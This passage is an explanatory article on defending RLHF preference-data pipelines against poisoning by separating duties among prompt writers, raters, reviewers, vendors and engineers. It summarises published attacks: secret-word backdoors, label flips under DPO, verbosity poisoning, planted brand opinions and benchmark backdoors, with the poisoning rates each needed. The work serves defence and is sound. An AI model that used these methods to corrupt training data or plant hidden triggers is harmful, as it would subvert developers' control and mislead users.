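# Separation of duties as a defense against poisoning of human feedback pipelines

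## How preference data are collected and what separation of duties means

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer gathers tens of thousands of these choices, often many more, and adjusts the model until it tends to write the preferred kind of answer. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. But everyone who handles the choices before they reach the developer has a little influence over the finished model, and some of those people may want to misuse it.

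Accounting departments have long faced a similar problem. They split a payment into steps and give the steps to different people, so that nobody can both steal and hide the theft. Auditors call this separation of duties, or segregation of duties. Whether it would protect human feedback from deliberate corruption is an open question, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on such data. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from attacks that researchers staged on models, studies of paid online work, fraud records, and laboratory games about bribery. To interpret it, readers need to know who handles the feedback data and what each person could do to it.

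### One comparison, from prompt to model

A single comparison consists of one prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. For example, a prompt writer types "How long should I boil an egg?" and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives ten minutes for a firm yolk, and answer B gives an hour. A rater marks A as better, and the comparison becomes one record in what developers call preference data.

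The prompt writer and the rater are often the same person. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open model, describes raters who wrote a prompt and then chose between two sampled answers, with the results arriving in weekly batches. Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 was collected the same way. Rando and Tramèr used that dataset in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) to study what a malicious rater could do, and they point out that in each record, one person both chose the prompt and ranked the answers. In a footnote, they suggest making the process more robust by giving the two jobs to different people, which is separation of duties, though they don't use the term. They add that Anthropic's team had not explored this because one rater per prompt already gave good results.

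Next, a reviewer may check the rater's work and accept or reject it. The amount of checking varies widely. In MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, four people from a pool of 227 judged every comparison, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *ResponseRank* trained on only one of the four judgments, picked at random, to imitate typical RLHF data collection, where by the paper's account a single unconfirmed judgment is normal. Image datasets can involve more checking. *HPSv3* (2025) reports 9 to 19 raters for each pair of pictures, and an entry test in which candidates had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly against a set rated by professional artists. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students and discarded 15% of the samples because the raters could not agree.

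The developer often employs none of these people. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) noted that professional workforces were by then producing the data for the most popular models. When an outside labelling firm, or vendor, runs such a workforce, it recruits and pays the raters, assigns the work and delivers finished batches.

At the developer, an engineer filters the batch and mixes it with other data. This step gets less attention than the rating but has more influence on the final data. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's 2022 team kept only comparisons in which the rater had expressed more than the weakest available preference, then treated them all as binary and gave them equal weight. The egg answers, where one is obviously better, would count as much as a pair that differed slightly in tone. Filters can also reverse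 raters' choices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a pair of scoring models to select which recorded choices to keep and which to reverse. People who reviewed the results agreed with 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the reversed ones. With an older scoring model in the same position, agreement on the reversed pairs fell to 57%, close to chance. A good filter could undo a rater's sabotage, but a bad one, or one that somebody has tampered with, can corrupt far more comparisons than a rater could, and much faster.

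The engineer then trains a second model, called a reward model, on the surviving comparisons. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score that matches the raters' judgement as closely as possible. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human chooses between answers in this last stage, so a malicious rater can influence it only through the reward model and, where the developer reuses the raters' prompts, through those prompts. Some newer methods leave out the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that direct preference optimisation and related methods train the language model directly on the preference data, which removes one layer between the rater and the product.

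Reward models can also influence the collection of new preference data. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using the latest reward models to rank candidate answers in advance, as initial guidance for the human raters. This saves effort, but it also means that a corrupted reward model could sway the raters whose next batch of choices ought to correct it.

### What a flipped label does to the reward model

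Reward models usually rest on a simple assumption about choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a large gap gives near certainty. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

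−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives the ten-minute egg a score of 2 and the hour-long egg a score of 1. An honest rater picks the ten-minute answer, A. A malicious rater shown the same two answers commits a label flip by deliberately marking the worse one, B, as better.

| | Honest label: A chosen | Flipped label: B chosen |
|---|---|---|
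| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | 1 | −1 |
| Probability the reward model gave this choice | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Push on A's score | up 0.27 | down 0.73 |
| Push on B's score | down 0.27 | up 0.73 |

The push is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability in the second row. Flipping the label reverses the push and makes it about 2.7 times as strong, because the model gave the flipped choice a lower probability. In general the ratio is e raised to the score gap, so a flipped label has the most force on the comparisons the model has learned best. At a gap of 3, it pushes about 20 times as hard as an unflipped label.

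Honest comparisons counteract the false ones, though. If many people judge the same pair and a share q of them choose the worse answer, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals log((1 − q)/q). If one label in ten is flipped, the gap is about 2.2, and the better answer, A, still scores well above the other. The order changes only when more than half the labels are false. An attacker who flips occasional labels across the whole dataset therefore shrinks the score gaps without reversing the order of the answers.

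*TaP* (2025) found just under 80% agreement between human raters on 300 samples. If raters independently pick the more popular answer with the same probability, each one chooses the less popular answer on roughly one item in nine. Most of the strange choices a reviewer finds are honest differences of taste or mistakes, which weakens any control that relies on comparing raters' answers.

### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

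NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Label flipping is the restricted form in which the adversary can change only the labels. In a backdoor attack, the adversary makes the model behave in a chosen way whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and normally otherwise.

A prankster might want a cooking assistant to recommend absurd boiling times, but only to people who use the word "marigold". The prankster rates ordinary prompts honestly and well, but on a few prompts containing the word, prefers the answer that says to boil an egg for an hour. These flipped labels are a tiny share of the whole dataset, but they make up 100% of the comparisons containing "marigold", since no honest rater has any reason to use the word. In the formula for the score gap, there are therefore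 no honest labels to offset them. The reward model can learn that an hour is right after "marigold" and ten minutes is right otherwise, and a test on ordinary recipes will not reveal the problem. Experiments on real reward models confirm this with a small fraction of the data poisoned.

Separation of duties matters here because the prankster has to both put the trigger into a prompt and make the choice on that prompt. Under the usual arrangement, one person does both. If somebody else rates the prompt, the prankster can still plant the word, but the rating will most likely be honest. NIST calls this weaker position clean-label poisoning, where the attacker supplies examples and others label them, and notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples to work. Most of the underlying research concerned classifiers, largely of images, so it is only weak evidence that splitting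 the roles would help protect preference data.

An attacker who only rates cannot introduce a secret word, but can still flip every comparison on a topic that comes up naturally, such as eggs. If few other raters see that topic, the formula again favours the attacker. Neither role lets the attacker write the answers, which come from the model. Rando and Tramèr observe that this is partly why human feedback is harder to poison than training data in which people supply the text themselves.

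### Separation of duties, from ledgers to computers

In accounting, separation of duties assigns four tasks to different people: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording what happened, and checking the record against the facts. A storekeeper who also keeps the stock ledger can steal a crate and record it as damaged. If a bookkeeper keeps the ledger and a third person counts the stock, the missing crate shows up as a mismatch between the two. The storekeeper can still steal the crate, but now needs an accomplice to hide the theft.

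The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that reports to the US Congress, keeps this structure in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the manual that federal managers work from. GAO tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, and to design alternative controls where a shortage of staff or some other factor makes this impractical. It also warns that separation cannot absolutely prevent people from getting round the controls, because two or more employees may collude, that is, secretly cooperate when the control assumes they act independently.

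David Clark and David Wilson brought the idea into computer security in 1987 with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military systems mainly guarded secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about false entries and control them in two ways. Well-formed transactions let users change data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent. Separation of duty divides each operation into parts and has a different person carry out each part. In 1990, Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* restated the reasoning behind this second control. A computer's records are supposed to match things in the world, but the computer normally can't verify the match directly, so the organisation secures it indirectly by dividing the work.

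Preference data fit that description closely. The record "A is better than B" is supposed to match what a careful person would honestly prefer, and no program can look that up.

Nash and Poland contributed a distinction between two ways of dividing the work, which they illustrated with invoices. Under what they call static separation, roles are fixed, so clerks only enter invoices, purchasing officers only verify that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and supervisors only authorise payment. Real offices seldom work this way. An idle purchasing officer will enter a few invoices when they pile up, but will never verify an invoice he entered. Nash and Poland therefore proposed "object based" separation, in which a person may perform a step on an item if that person has permission for that type of step and has performed no other step on that item. Each record carries a label identifying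 everyone who has acted on it, and the system checks the label before letting anyone proceed.

In a feedback pipeline, fixed roles would mean that one workforce writes prompts and another does the rating. Separation per item would let everyone do both, as long as nobody rates their own prompts. The per-item rule is much cheaper for a vendor because any worker can fill any gap, and it stops a lone prankster just as well. However, it is more vulnerable to friends agreeing to rate each other's prompts, unless the system also assigns prompts to raters at random. Both rules identify workers by their accounts on the labelling platform, so one person with two accounts can rate their own prompts without breaking either rule.

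Nash and Poland also warn against rules that are too strict to be practical. If only one authorised person is in the office over lunch and the system blocks that person, staff will borrow a colleague's password, which defeats the separation. Staff at a labelling firm with a deadline face the same temptation.

Three further controls usually accompany the basic split. Dual review requires a second person to judge or approve the same item. In the strong form, a second rater chooses without seeing the first choice. In the weaker form, a reviewer looks at the choice and clicks "accept". Rotation regularly changes who works on what, or with whom, so that colluders cannot count on being assigned together. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held payment-authentication device that combined dual review with rotation. Every payment instruction needed approval from one officer in a "Green" team and one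 in a "Yellow" team, and each day managers activated at most two officers from each team, expressly to impede collusion. In an independent audit, someone outside the production line re-checks a sample of finished work.

### The four duties in a preference pipeline

| Duty | In a payment | In preference data | Usually in the hands of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Approving the payment | Accepting a comparison into the dataset | Reviewer, vendor manager |
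| Holding | Keeping the cash or goods | Storing, filtering and mixing the data | Vendor's technical staff, developer's engineer |
| Recording | Writing the ledger entry | Writing the prompt and marking the choice | Prompt writer, rater |
| Checking | Comparing ledger and bank statement | Re-rating a sample, testing the trained model | Reviewer, auditor, evaluation team |

Separation of duties is harder to apply to preference data in one important respect, which is that preferences have no independent record to check against. An accountant can compare the ledger with a bank statement that the thief did not write, but checking a preference mostly means asking another person's opinion. The nearest substitute is the gold question, a test item with a known answer mixed into the work to check raters. It works well for simple questions but badly for the subtle or contested comparisons that developers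 most need people for, and it doesn't show how a rater behaves on the other items. With Nash and Poland's payment device, clerks could enter instructions without a password because the approving officers were responsible for checking the entries. Review offers less protection for preference data, because a reviewer who disagrees with a rater often has no other evidence that the rater is wrong.

The table also shows that the same party can hold several duties. The vendor recruits the raters, employs the reviewers and delivers the data it has approved, so one firm can do the authorising, the recording and much of the checking, and that firm earns more when more work is approved.

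### Who might corrupt the data, and why

The possible culprits differ in how many duties they can reach.

- One rater, acting alone, controls the choices on the items assigned to that account, and the prompts as well where the jobs are combined.
- Colluding raters pool their items and can confirm one another's false choices. What counts is their corrupt share, written f: the fraction of all rating work done by people in the one group.
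- One person with many accounts has the same reach as a colluding group without the risk that a partner talks. The research literature calls these Sybil accounts; "fake accounts" will do here.
- A reviewer can wave through a confederate's flips, or reject honest work until the remaining data lean the desired way, without ever marking a false choice.
- A vendor manager decides who gets hired, who rates what and who reviews whom, and can therefore undo rotation and dual review while every record still looks correct.
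- A developer's engineer can alter the filter, the mixture or the stored labels after all the human checks are over.

Splitting the rating work among several people substantially limits how much a single rater can poison the data, but it doesn't stop an engineer from altering the data or the filtering code. Guarding against that requires a different control, such as having a second engineer approve any change to either.

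A person's motive matters as much as their position. Most dishonesty in paid rating is probably cheating for pay, such as clicking at random to finish sooner, copying a colleague's answers, or renting out an account, by people who don't care what the model learns. Someone who picks at random is wrong about half the time on clear-cut items, with no consistent direction to the errors. If such people do a tenth of the work, they flip about a twentieth of the labels. By the formula above, this shrinks the gaps between scores but doesn't change the order of the answers. Gold questions and agreement checks are good at finding these raters because their work is poor throughout.

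A saboteur who wants to change the model has every reason to pass each gold question, agree with colleagues, and lie only on the few comparisons that matter to the attack. A quality score that exposes cheats will therefore rank the saboteur near the top. In practice, though, cheating can make sabotage easier. A saboteur can use a market in rented accounts, or a chat group where raters share answers to get paid faster, to get around any rule that depends on different accounts belonging to different people.

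## Experiments that poison preference data

Several research groups have poisoned preference data to find out how little an attack requires. They simulated the attack by using software to edit some of the records in an existing dataset, then trained a model on the result and measured how it behaved. The attacks needed between 0.3% and 25% of the comparisons, depending on the experiment. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers assumed an attacker could see and change. A rater who has to work with whatever prompts arrive is in a much weaker position than an engineer who can read the whole dataset and edit any record in it.

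### One person writes the prompts and rates the answers

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr ran an experiment that later work often uses for comparison. Their attacker is a rater in a pipeline like Anthropic's who wants to create a universal backdoor, a secret word that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. The attacker writes harmful prompts containing the word and marks the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, about 42,500 comparisons, and in a random subset added the word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

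They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless answer higher. The smaller model gave these results:

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy when the prompt contains the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

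Guessing would score 50%, but with only 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the secret word was present. At a 5% poisoning rate the reversal was almost complete, since a model that reversed all its ordinary judgements would score about 27%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell, so a developer who tested only those would not notice the poisoning. The larger model behaved similarly, dropping from 76.3% to 45.1% at the lowest poisoning rate. Six other secret strings also worked, including a single character.

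The finished language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The researchers had language models answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger word, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model. The backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. Two changes lowered this to 3%. One was a second pass through the training prompts, which produced a weaker backdoor than poisoning 5% did. The other was to poison only prompts about a single topic, murder, but the backdoor then rarely worked on other topics.

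Five percent of this dataset is more than 2,000 comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker. They suspect that reinforcement learning resists small doses of poison because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among raters. With large doses, though, reinforcement learning helped the attacker by making the secret word unlock harmful answers on new topics. The word did not do this when they trained language models simply to imitate the preferred answers in the same poisoned data.

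These models date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards. The two sizes were equally vulnerable, but two sizes are too few to infer much about a model hundreds of times larger.

### What would change if someone else rated the prompt

Rando and Tramèr did not test the split they suggested in their footnote, but it's possible to work out roughly what would happen.

If the attacker writes 5% of the prompts, all containing the secret word, and honest raters judge the answers, each record pairs the word with a label that favours the harmless answer. The reward model learns that the word makes no difference, and the attacker's prompts in effect provide extra safety training. An honest rater might also notice the odd word recurring and report it. When different people write the prompts and rate the answers, the original attack takes at least two people, and the accomplice has to be assigned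 a planted prompt to rate falsely, which depends on how the platform distributes the work.

The experiment also rests on two assumptions, and a developer could break either of them.

Nobody checks the labels in this attack, although the false ones are in principle easy to spot because they call the more harmful answer harmless. In practice, the background noise is high. Even the unpoisoned reward model disagreed with the human label on about 27% of test pairs, which Rando and Tramèr describe as a strong result for such a difficult task. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't help either, because developers deliberately collect them to teach the model to refuse them.

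The other assumption is that the developer reuses the raters' prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. The language model then generates answers to the poisoned prompts, and the corrupted reward model gives the harmful answers high scores. If the developer took the prompts from another source, the language model would rarely see the secret word during training and would have little chance to earn those scores. This is untested, though Rando and Tramèr say that having more poisoned prompts at this stage helps the language model find the rewarded behaviour. Using separate prompts would also be an easy form of separation of duties to implement, since it only requires that the people whose ratings train the reward model do not supply the prompts used to train the language model.

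### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

A developer who uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a reward model, has no such later stage to protect. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before training, called the reference model, and scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely it has become since then:

score(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

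Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. If training has doubled the probability of the ten-minute egg answer and β is 0.1, the answer's score is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. DPO then applies the same loss as before, −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected). A flipped label therefore directly changes the probability of the model writing a given answer.

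Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the secret-word attack under DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, using the same Anthropic data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They compared poisoning random records with poisoning selected ones. To select records, they trained a model on the clean data and picked the comparisons where it scored the two answers furthest apart. By the formula in the previous section, these are the comparisons where flipping the label has the largest effect on training.

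GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the Llama 2 model averaged 2.26 with 0.5% of the records poisoned at random and 3.42 with 0.5% chosen carefully. Random poisoning produced a similar score, 3.43, with 4% of the records poisoned, eight times as many. The advantage of careful selection was very small after two passes, when the scores at 0.5% were 2.09 for chosen records and 1.99 for random ones.

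Choosing the records also requires access that no ordinary rater has. The attacker needs the complete dataset with its honest labels, a copy of the model, and the ability to edit other people's prompts and reverse their choices. The copy must be of the model being attacked, because the most useful 0.5% of records for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by only 22%, and those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with either. An engineer at the developer could do all of this, and so perhaps could technical staff at a vendor that knew which model the data were for. The 0.5% threshold therefore applies to an insider with access to the stored data, while the 4% to 5% needed for random poisoning is a better guide to what a rater would need.

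Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried flipping labels without changing the prompts. They aimed to make the model harmful in general, since there was no secret word to trigger the behaviour. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, the point at which true and false labels cancel out. The team called 25% impractical for a real attacker and concluded that developers should protect the integrity of their prompts.

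That is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the split between writing and rating. Taking away the attacker's control over prompts raised the share the attacker had to poison from 0.5% to about 25%. But the attacker's goal also changed. A generally harmful model is harder to produce and much easier to notice than a model with a hidden trigger, so part of the fifty-fold increase comes from the change of goal. Attackers with narrower goals can succeed with far fewer flipped labels.

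It remains unclear whether DPO is easier to poison than the older method. Pathmanathan and colleagues think it is, and suggest that the older method's two separate training steps protect it. But they took their figures for that method from Rando and Tramèr, who trained for one pass through the prompts in most of their runs, while the DPO models were trained for up to five.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reached a different conclusion by mathematics. They asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to steer a model towards a chosen target behaviour. For DPO, they proved that the number is at least roughly

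3.6 λ (d − s)² − N,

where d is the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the reference model, s is how near a miss the attacker will accept, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and N is the number of honest comparisons. Because the bound grows with the square of the distance, they concluded that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to training with a reward model, the further the attacker wants to drag the model.

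The bound has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. It subtracts N, the number of honest comparisons, so with 42,500 of them it guarantees nothing until the first term exceeds 42,500. It also assumes simplified models and an attacker who can invent any pair of answers. Developers have no good reason to rely on either method as a defence until someone runs the same attack against both on the same data.

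### Raters who can only flip labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *RLHFPoison* that secret-word attacks are unrealistic because annotators can typically change only the rankings. Anthropic's data are a counterexample, but many pipelines do work this way, with prompts taken from an existing collection. Those pipelines already have the split that Rando and Tramèr proposed, so the remaining threat is the damage a rater can do alone.

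Wang's team chose the subtle goal of making the model long-winded. AI companies usually charge by the amount of text, so longer answers cost customers more without seeming dangerous. The team flipped about 16,500 labels, or 5% of a safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons, each time changing a preference for the shorter answer into one for the longer. In one version they picked the pairs at random. In the other they searched the whole dataset for pairs that differed greatly in length and whose reversal would do little harm to the model's safety.

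| | No poisoning | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens (pieces of words) | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the unpoisoned model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Answers classed as harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The chosen flips lengthened the answers about twice as much as the random ones. They also did less damage to safety, the quality a developer would most likely check, which made the attack harder to notice.

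Wang and colleagues then built a backdoor without writing any prompts, by flipping labels only on questions that began with "How". The resulting model gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one on 70% of such questions and on 54% of other prompts. Assigning prompt writing to someone else would not prevent this attack, although honest labels on other "How" questions would weaken the effect of the false ones.

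How much honest labels help depends on how many of them involve answers similar to the attacker's target. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker a single target answer to promote or demote. In the promotion attack, the target was the answer that a clean reward model had scored lowest in the dataset. The attacker could flip any label and chose comparisons involving the answers most like the target. In a safety dataset of 30,000 comparisons, flipping only 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90, was enough to reach a 100% success rate, meaning that the reward model ranked the target above the other answers the team compared it with. The reward model's overall accuracy barely changed.

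The team attribute this to the dataset's fairly small number of prompts and answers, many of them repeated, which gave the target many near-copies. Ninety flips are a tiny share of 30,000 comparisons, but they can be a majority of the comparisons that affect the target. The effect is the same as with the word "marigold", although here the attacker planted nothing.

The finished language model was vulnerable as well. With a randomly chosen target, which the unpoisoned model produced less than 1% of the time, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the team flipped 1% of the labels and 99% when they flipped 5%. The language-model results come from a single training run, because repeating it was too expensive. In simulated robot control, where the team did repeat the runs, the attack was weaker. Flipping 10% of the labels succeeded about 90% of the time for one robot and only a little over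 50% for two others. The 0.3% figure is an extreme case, and it probably reflects datasets full of near-duplicates more than preference data in general. Still, the attack on the language model stayed close to 100% effective against defences borrowed from other kinds of poisoning.

Wu and colleagues imagine an attacker who opens fake accounts on a crowd-work site, gets hired through an outsourcing firm, or bribes existing raters, and they assume that money limits how many labels the attacker can flip. But real raters can flip only the comparisons that the platform gives them. If the platform assigns work at random, a group that does 1% of the rating will see about 1% of the target's near-copies, and the honest raters will easily outvote it. If workers pick their own tasks, or the vendor gives each topic to one small team, the group may see almost all of those near-copies. Random assignment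 would therefore take away what both of these label-flipping attacks rely on most, the freedom to choose which labels to flip.

### Why a varied dataset is harder to poison

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyzed mathematically how an attacker could choose which labels to flip in a simplified form of DPO. Flipping one label there shifts the gradient, which determines how training updates the model's parameters, by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The attacker must then find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the required total. This is very hard to solve exactly in general, but they found two methods that often succeed and proved conditions under which no attack of a given size can.

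Let G be the total push the attacker needs, B the largest push from any single flip, and μ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the two most similar comparisons in the dataset are aligned. If the attacker needs to hit the target exactly, no set of K flips can work when

G² > B² (K + μK(K − 1)).

Suppose the attacker needs ten times the push of the strongest flip, so that G = 10B. If all the comparisons push in unrelated directions, μ is 0 and the right-hand side is B² × K, so the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If two comparisons push in exactly the same direction, μ is 1, the right-hand side becomes B² × K², and the guaranteed minimum drops to 10. This fits the earlier result on near-duplicates, where a few flips that all pointed the same way were enough. Giving each rater a wide mixture of topics may also help, since flips scattered across unrelated subjects are less likely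 to add up. But the guarantee is fragile in practice, because a single pair of duplicates anywhere in the data sets μ to 1.

The experiments with real data were very small. The team selected 7 of 50 comparisons from a collection of Reddit answers and calculated what model would result from flipping them. Given only that model as a target, both of the team's methods recovered exactly those seven, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in about a seventh of a millisecond. Finding good flips in a dataset of this size takes almost no computing power. The attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the data and permission to change them.

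### Suppliers who deliver whole comparisons

A vendor, or anyone who contributes to a public dataset, may be able to provide entire records, including the answers. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack, with the aim of making a model praise or criticise a chosen name at every opportunity. The experiments used six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, each with a positive and a negative version. Another language model wrote answers that mentioned the name but otherwise resembled the good answers already in the data. The team added 3,500 comparisons containing these answers to a dataset of 349,000 (1%), and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (4.6%).

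In the smaller dataset, the clean reward models preferred the planted answer to the original good one 22% of the time, and the poisoned models 88% of the time. In the larger dataset, the figure rose from 65% to 90%, so poisoning accounted for less of the preference there. In the final stage, the language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the language model was trained on the selected answers. After three rounds, the team counted an attack as successful if the name appeared with the intended tone in at least 10% of answers and was becoming more common. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded.

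Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve positive attacks, the model mentioned the name in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question. Any tester who read a few answers would notice this, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would consider it a failure. Five of the negative attacks hardly worked, with the name appearing in at most 3% of answers.

Baumgärtner and colleagues used the poisoned records in two stages of training. They first trained the language model to imitate the preferred answers, which taught it to mention the name. The reward model, trained on the same data, then rewarded it for doing so. They propose using different sources of data for the two stages. As a partial test, they had a clean reward model choose among answers written by the poisoned language models. It picked few answers containing the name unless most of the candidates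 contained it. They did not train a language model on these choices, so the test doesn't show what a full training run with separate data would produce.

They also estimated that an attacker who could reach just the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the name in more than about 5% of its answers, because a reward model can only select among answers the language model generates. A famous soft drink might reach that rate more easily than an obscure company.

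This separates duties between suppliers. One firm supplies the training data for the language model and another supplies it for the reward model, so a dishonest supplier controls the data for only one model. The benefit disappears if both firms buy data from the same subcontractor or copy from the same public dataset.

Developers may not be able to recognise a dishonest supplier by the quality of its data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned datasets that raised a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models, so a developer would have good reason to adopt them. Poisoning between 2% and 10% of the examples improved the score in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario tested. The hidden behaviour appeared on at least 82% of the inputs meant to trigger it.

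In one scenario the attacker also controlled the benchmark and put the same shortcut in the training data and the test, so that the poisoned model would do well. This would be prevented if someone other than the supplier wrote the test. But the attack also worked when the attacker left the test alone. The experiments used ordinary training examples, each with one correct response, so the percentages do not carry over to preference comparisons. The general problem still applies, because a model can score well on tests and have a backdoor that nobody thought to test for.

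### Thresholds from random poisoning can mislead

This research is reassuring mostly because Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of the records, chosen at random, to corrupt a finished model. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with such figures. They varied only which examples they poisoned, keeping everything else constant, including the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

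In one of their tests, the attacker wanted a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmless requests whenever a certain date appeared. With four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, random sets of poisoned examples succeeded 4% of the time on average, while the best set the team's search method found succeeded 72% of the time. The attack depended on combining different examples. When the team built a set by repeatedly adding the most useful example, the success rate was zero with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four, but repeating the single best example four times did not work.

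The attacker in these experiments writes both the request and the response, as in ordinary training by imitation, and so has more control than any rater. Finding that 72% set also took 1,500 rounds of training and testing a model, whereas raters never learn how their labels affected the model. They could practice on an open model on their own, though, and some of the results would carry over. For two of the three behaviours, the sets the team chose using one model beat random sets on six of nine other models, and for the third, on four of nine.

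The evidence is mixed on whether it helps an attacker to choose carefully which comparisons to poison. Careful choice made a very large difference under DPO and a clear one in attacks that promoted long-winded answers. When Rando and Tramèr chose the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness, however, the results were close to those of random choice. So 5% is a fair estimate for a rater who poisons comparisons without selecting them, but a developer shouldn't treat it as a safe limit.

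### The powers behind each attack

The table below lists the attacks on preference data, the powers each one needs, and a division of work that would deny the attacker one of those powers. The last column is inference, because none of the experiments tested an attack on a pipeline whose roles were split among different people. Every entry in that column assumes that those people do not collude.

| Attack | Powers the attacker needs | Share poisoned and result | Division of work that would remove a power |
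|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word, Rando and Tramèr | Write a prompt and rate its answers; see the same prompts return in the final stage | 5%: backdoor in the finished model | Someone else rates each prompt; other people supply the prompts for the final stage |
| Secret word under DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Read all the data; train a copy of the model; edit other people's prompts and labels | 0.5%: same harm as 4% poisoned at random | A second engineer approves every change to stored records |
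| Flips under DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Read all the data; train a copy of the model; flip any label | About 25%: general harmfulness | As above; separate prompt writers would add nothing |
| Longer answers, Wang and colleagues | Read all the data; flip any label | 5%: longer answers on 73% of prompts | The platform assigns comparisons at random, so raters cannot choose them |
| Promoting one answer, Wu and colleagues | Find the comparisons closest to the target; flip their labels | 0.3%: reward model puts the target on top | Random assignment, with many different raters on each topic |
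| Calculated flips, Yang and colleagues | Read all the data and the model's internal features; flip any label | 7 of 50 comparisons: model moves to the chosen target | People who can analyse the full dataset have no permission to change labels |
| Planted opinions, Baumgärtner and colleagues | Write the answers and label them; supply data to two training stages | 1% to 4.6%: 18 of 24 attacks succeed | The developer's own model writes the answers; different suppliers serve the two stages |

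## The arithmetic of splitting, doubling and rotating work

Any of these divisions of work fails if the right people collude. How many people that takes depends largely on how the platform assigns work, and simple probability gives a rough answer. The example here uses 42,530 comparisons, about the size of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, and 1,000 raters who each do roughly 43 of them. Five raters collude, so the corrupt share f is 0.5%. Nobody has checked these calculations against a real labelling workforce. They show what each control can do when its assumptions hold, and how quickly the protection disappears when they don't.

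### Splitting writing from rating

When the same person writes a prompt and rates the answers, the five colluders can poison about 213 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data. That share was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model, but corrupting the finished language model required poisoning about 5%.

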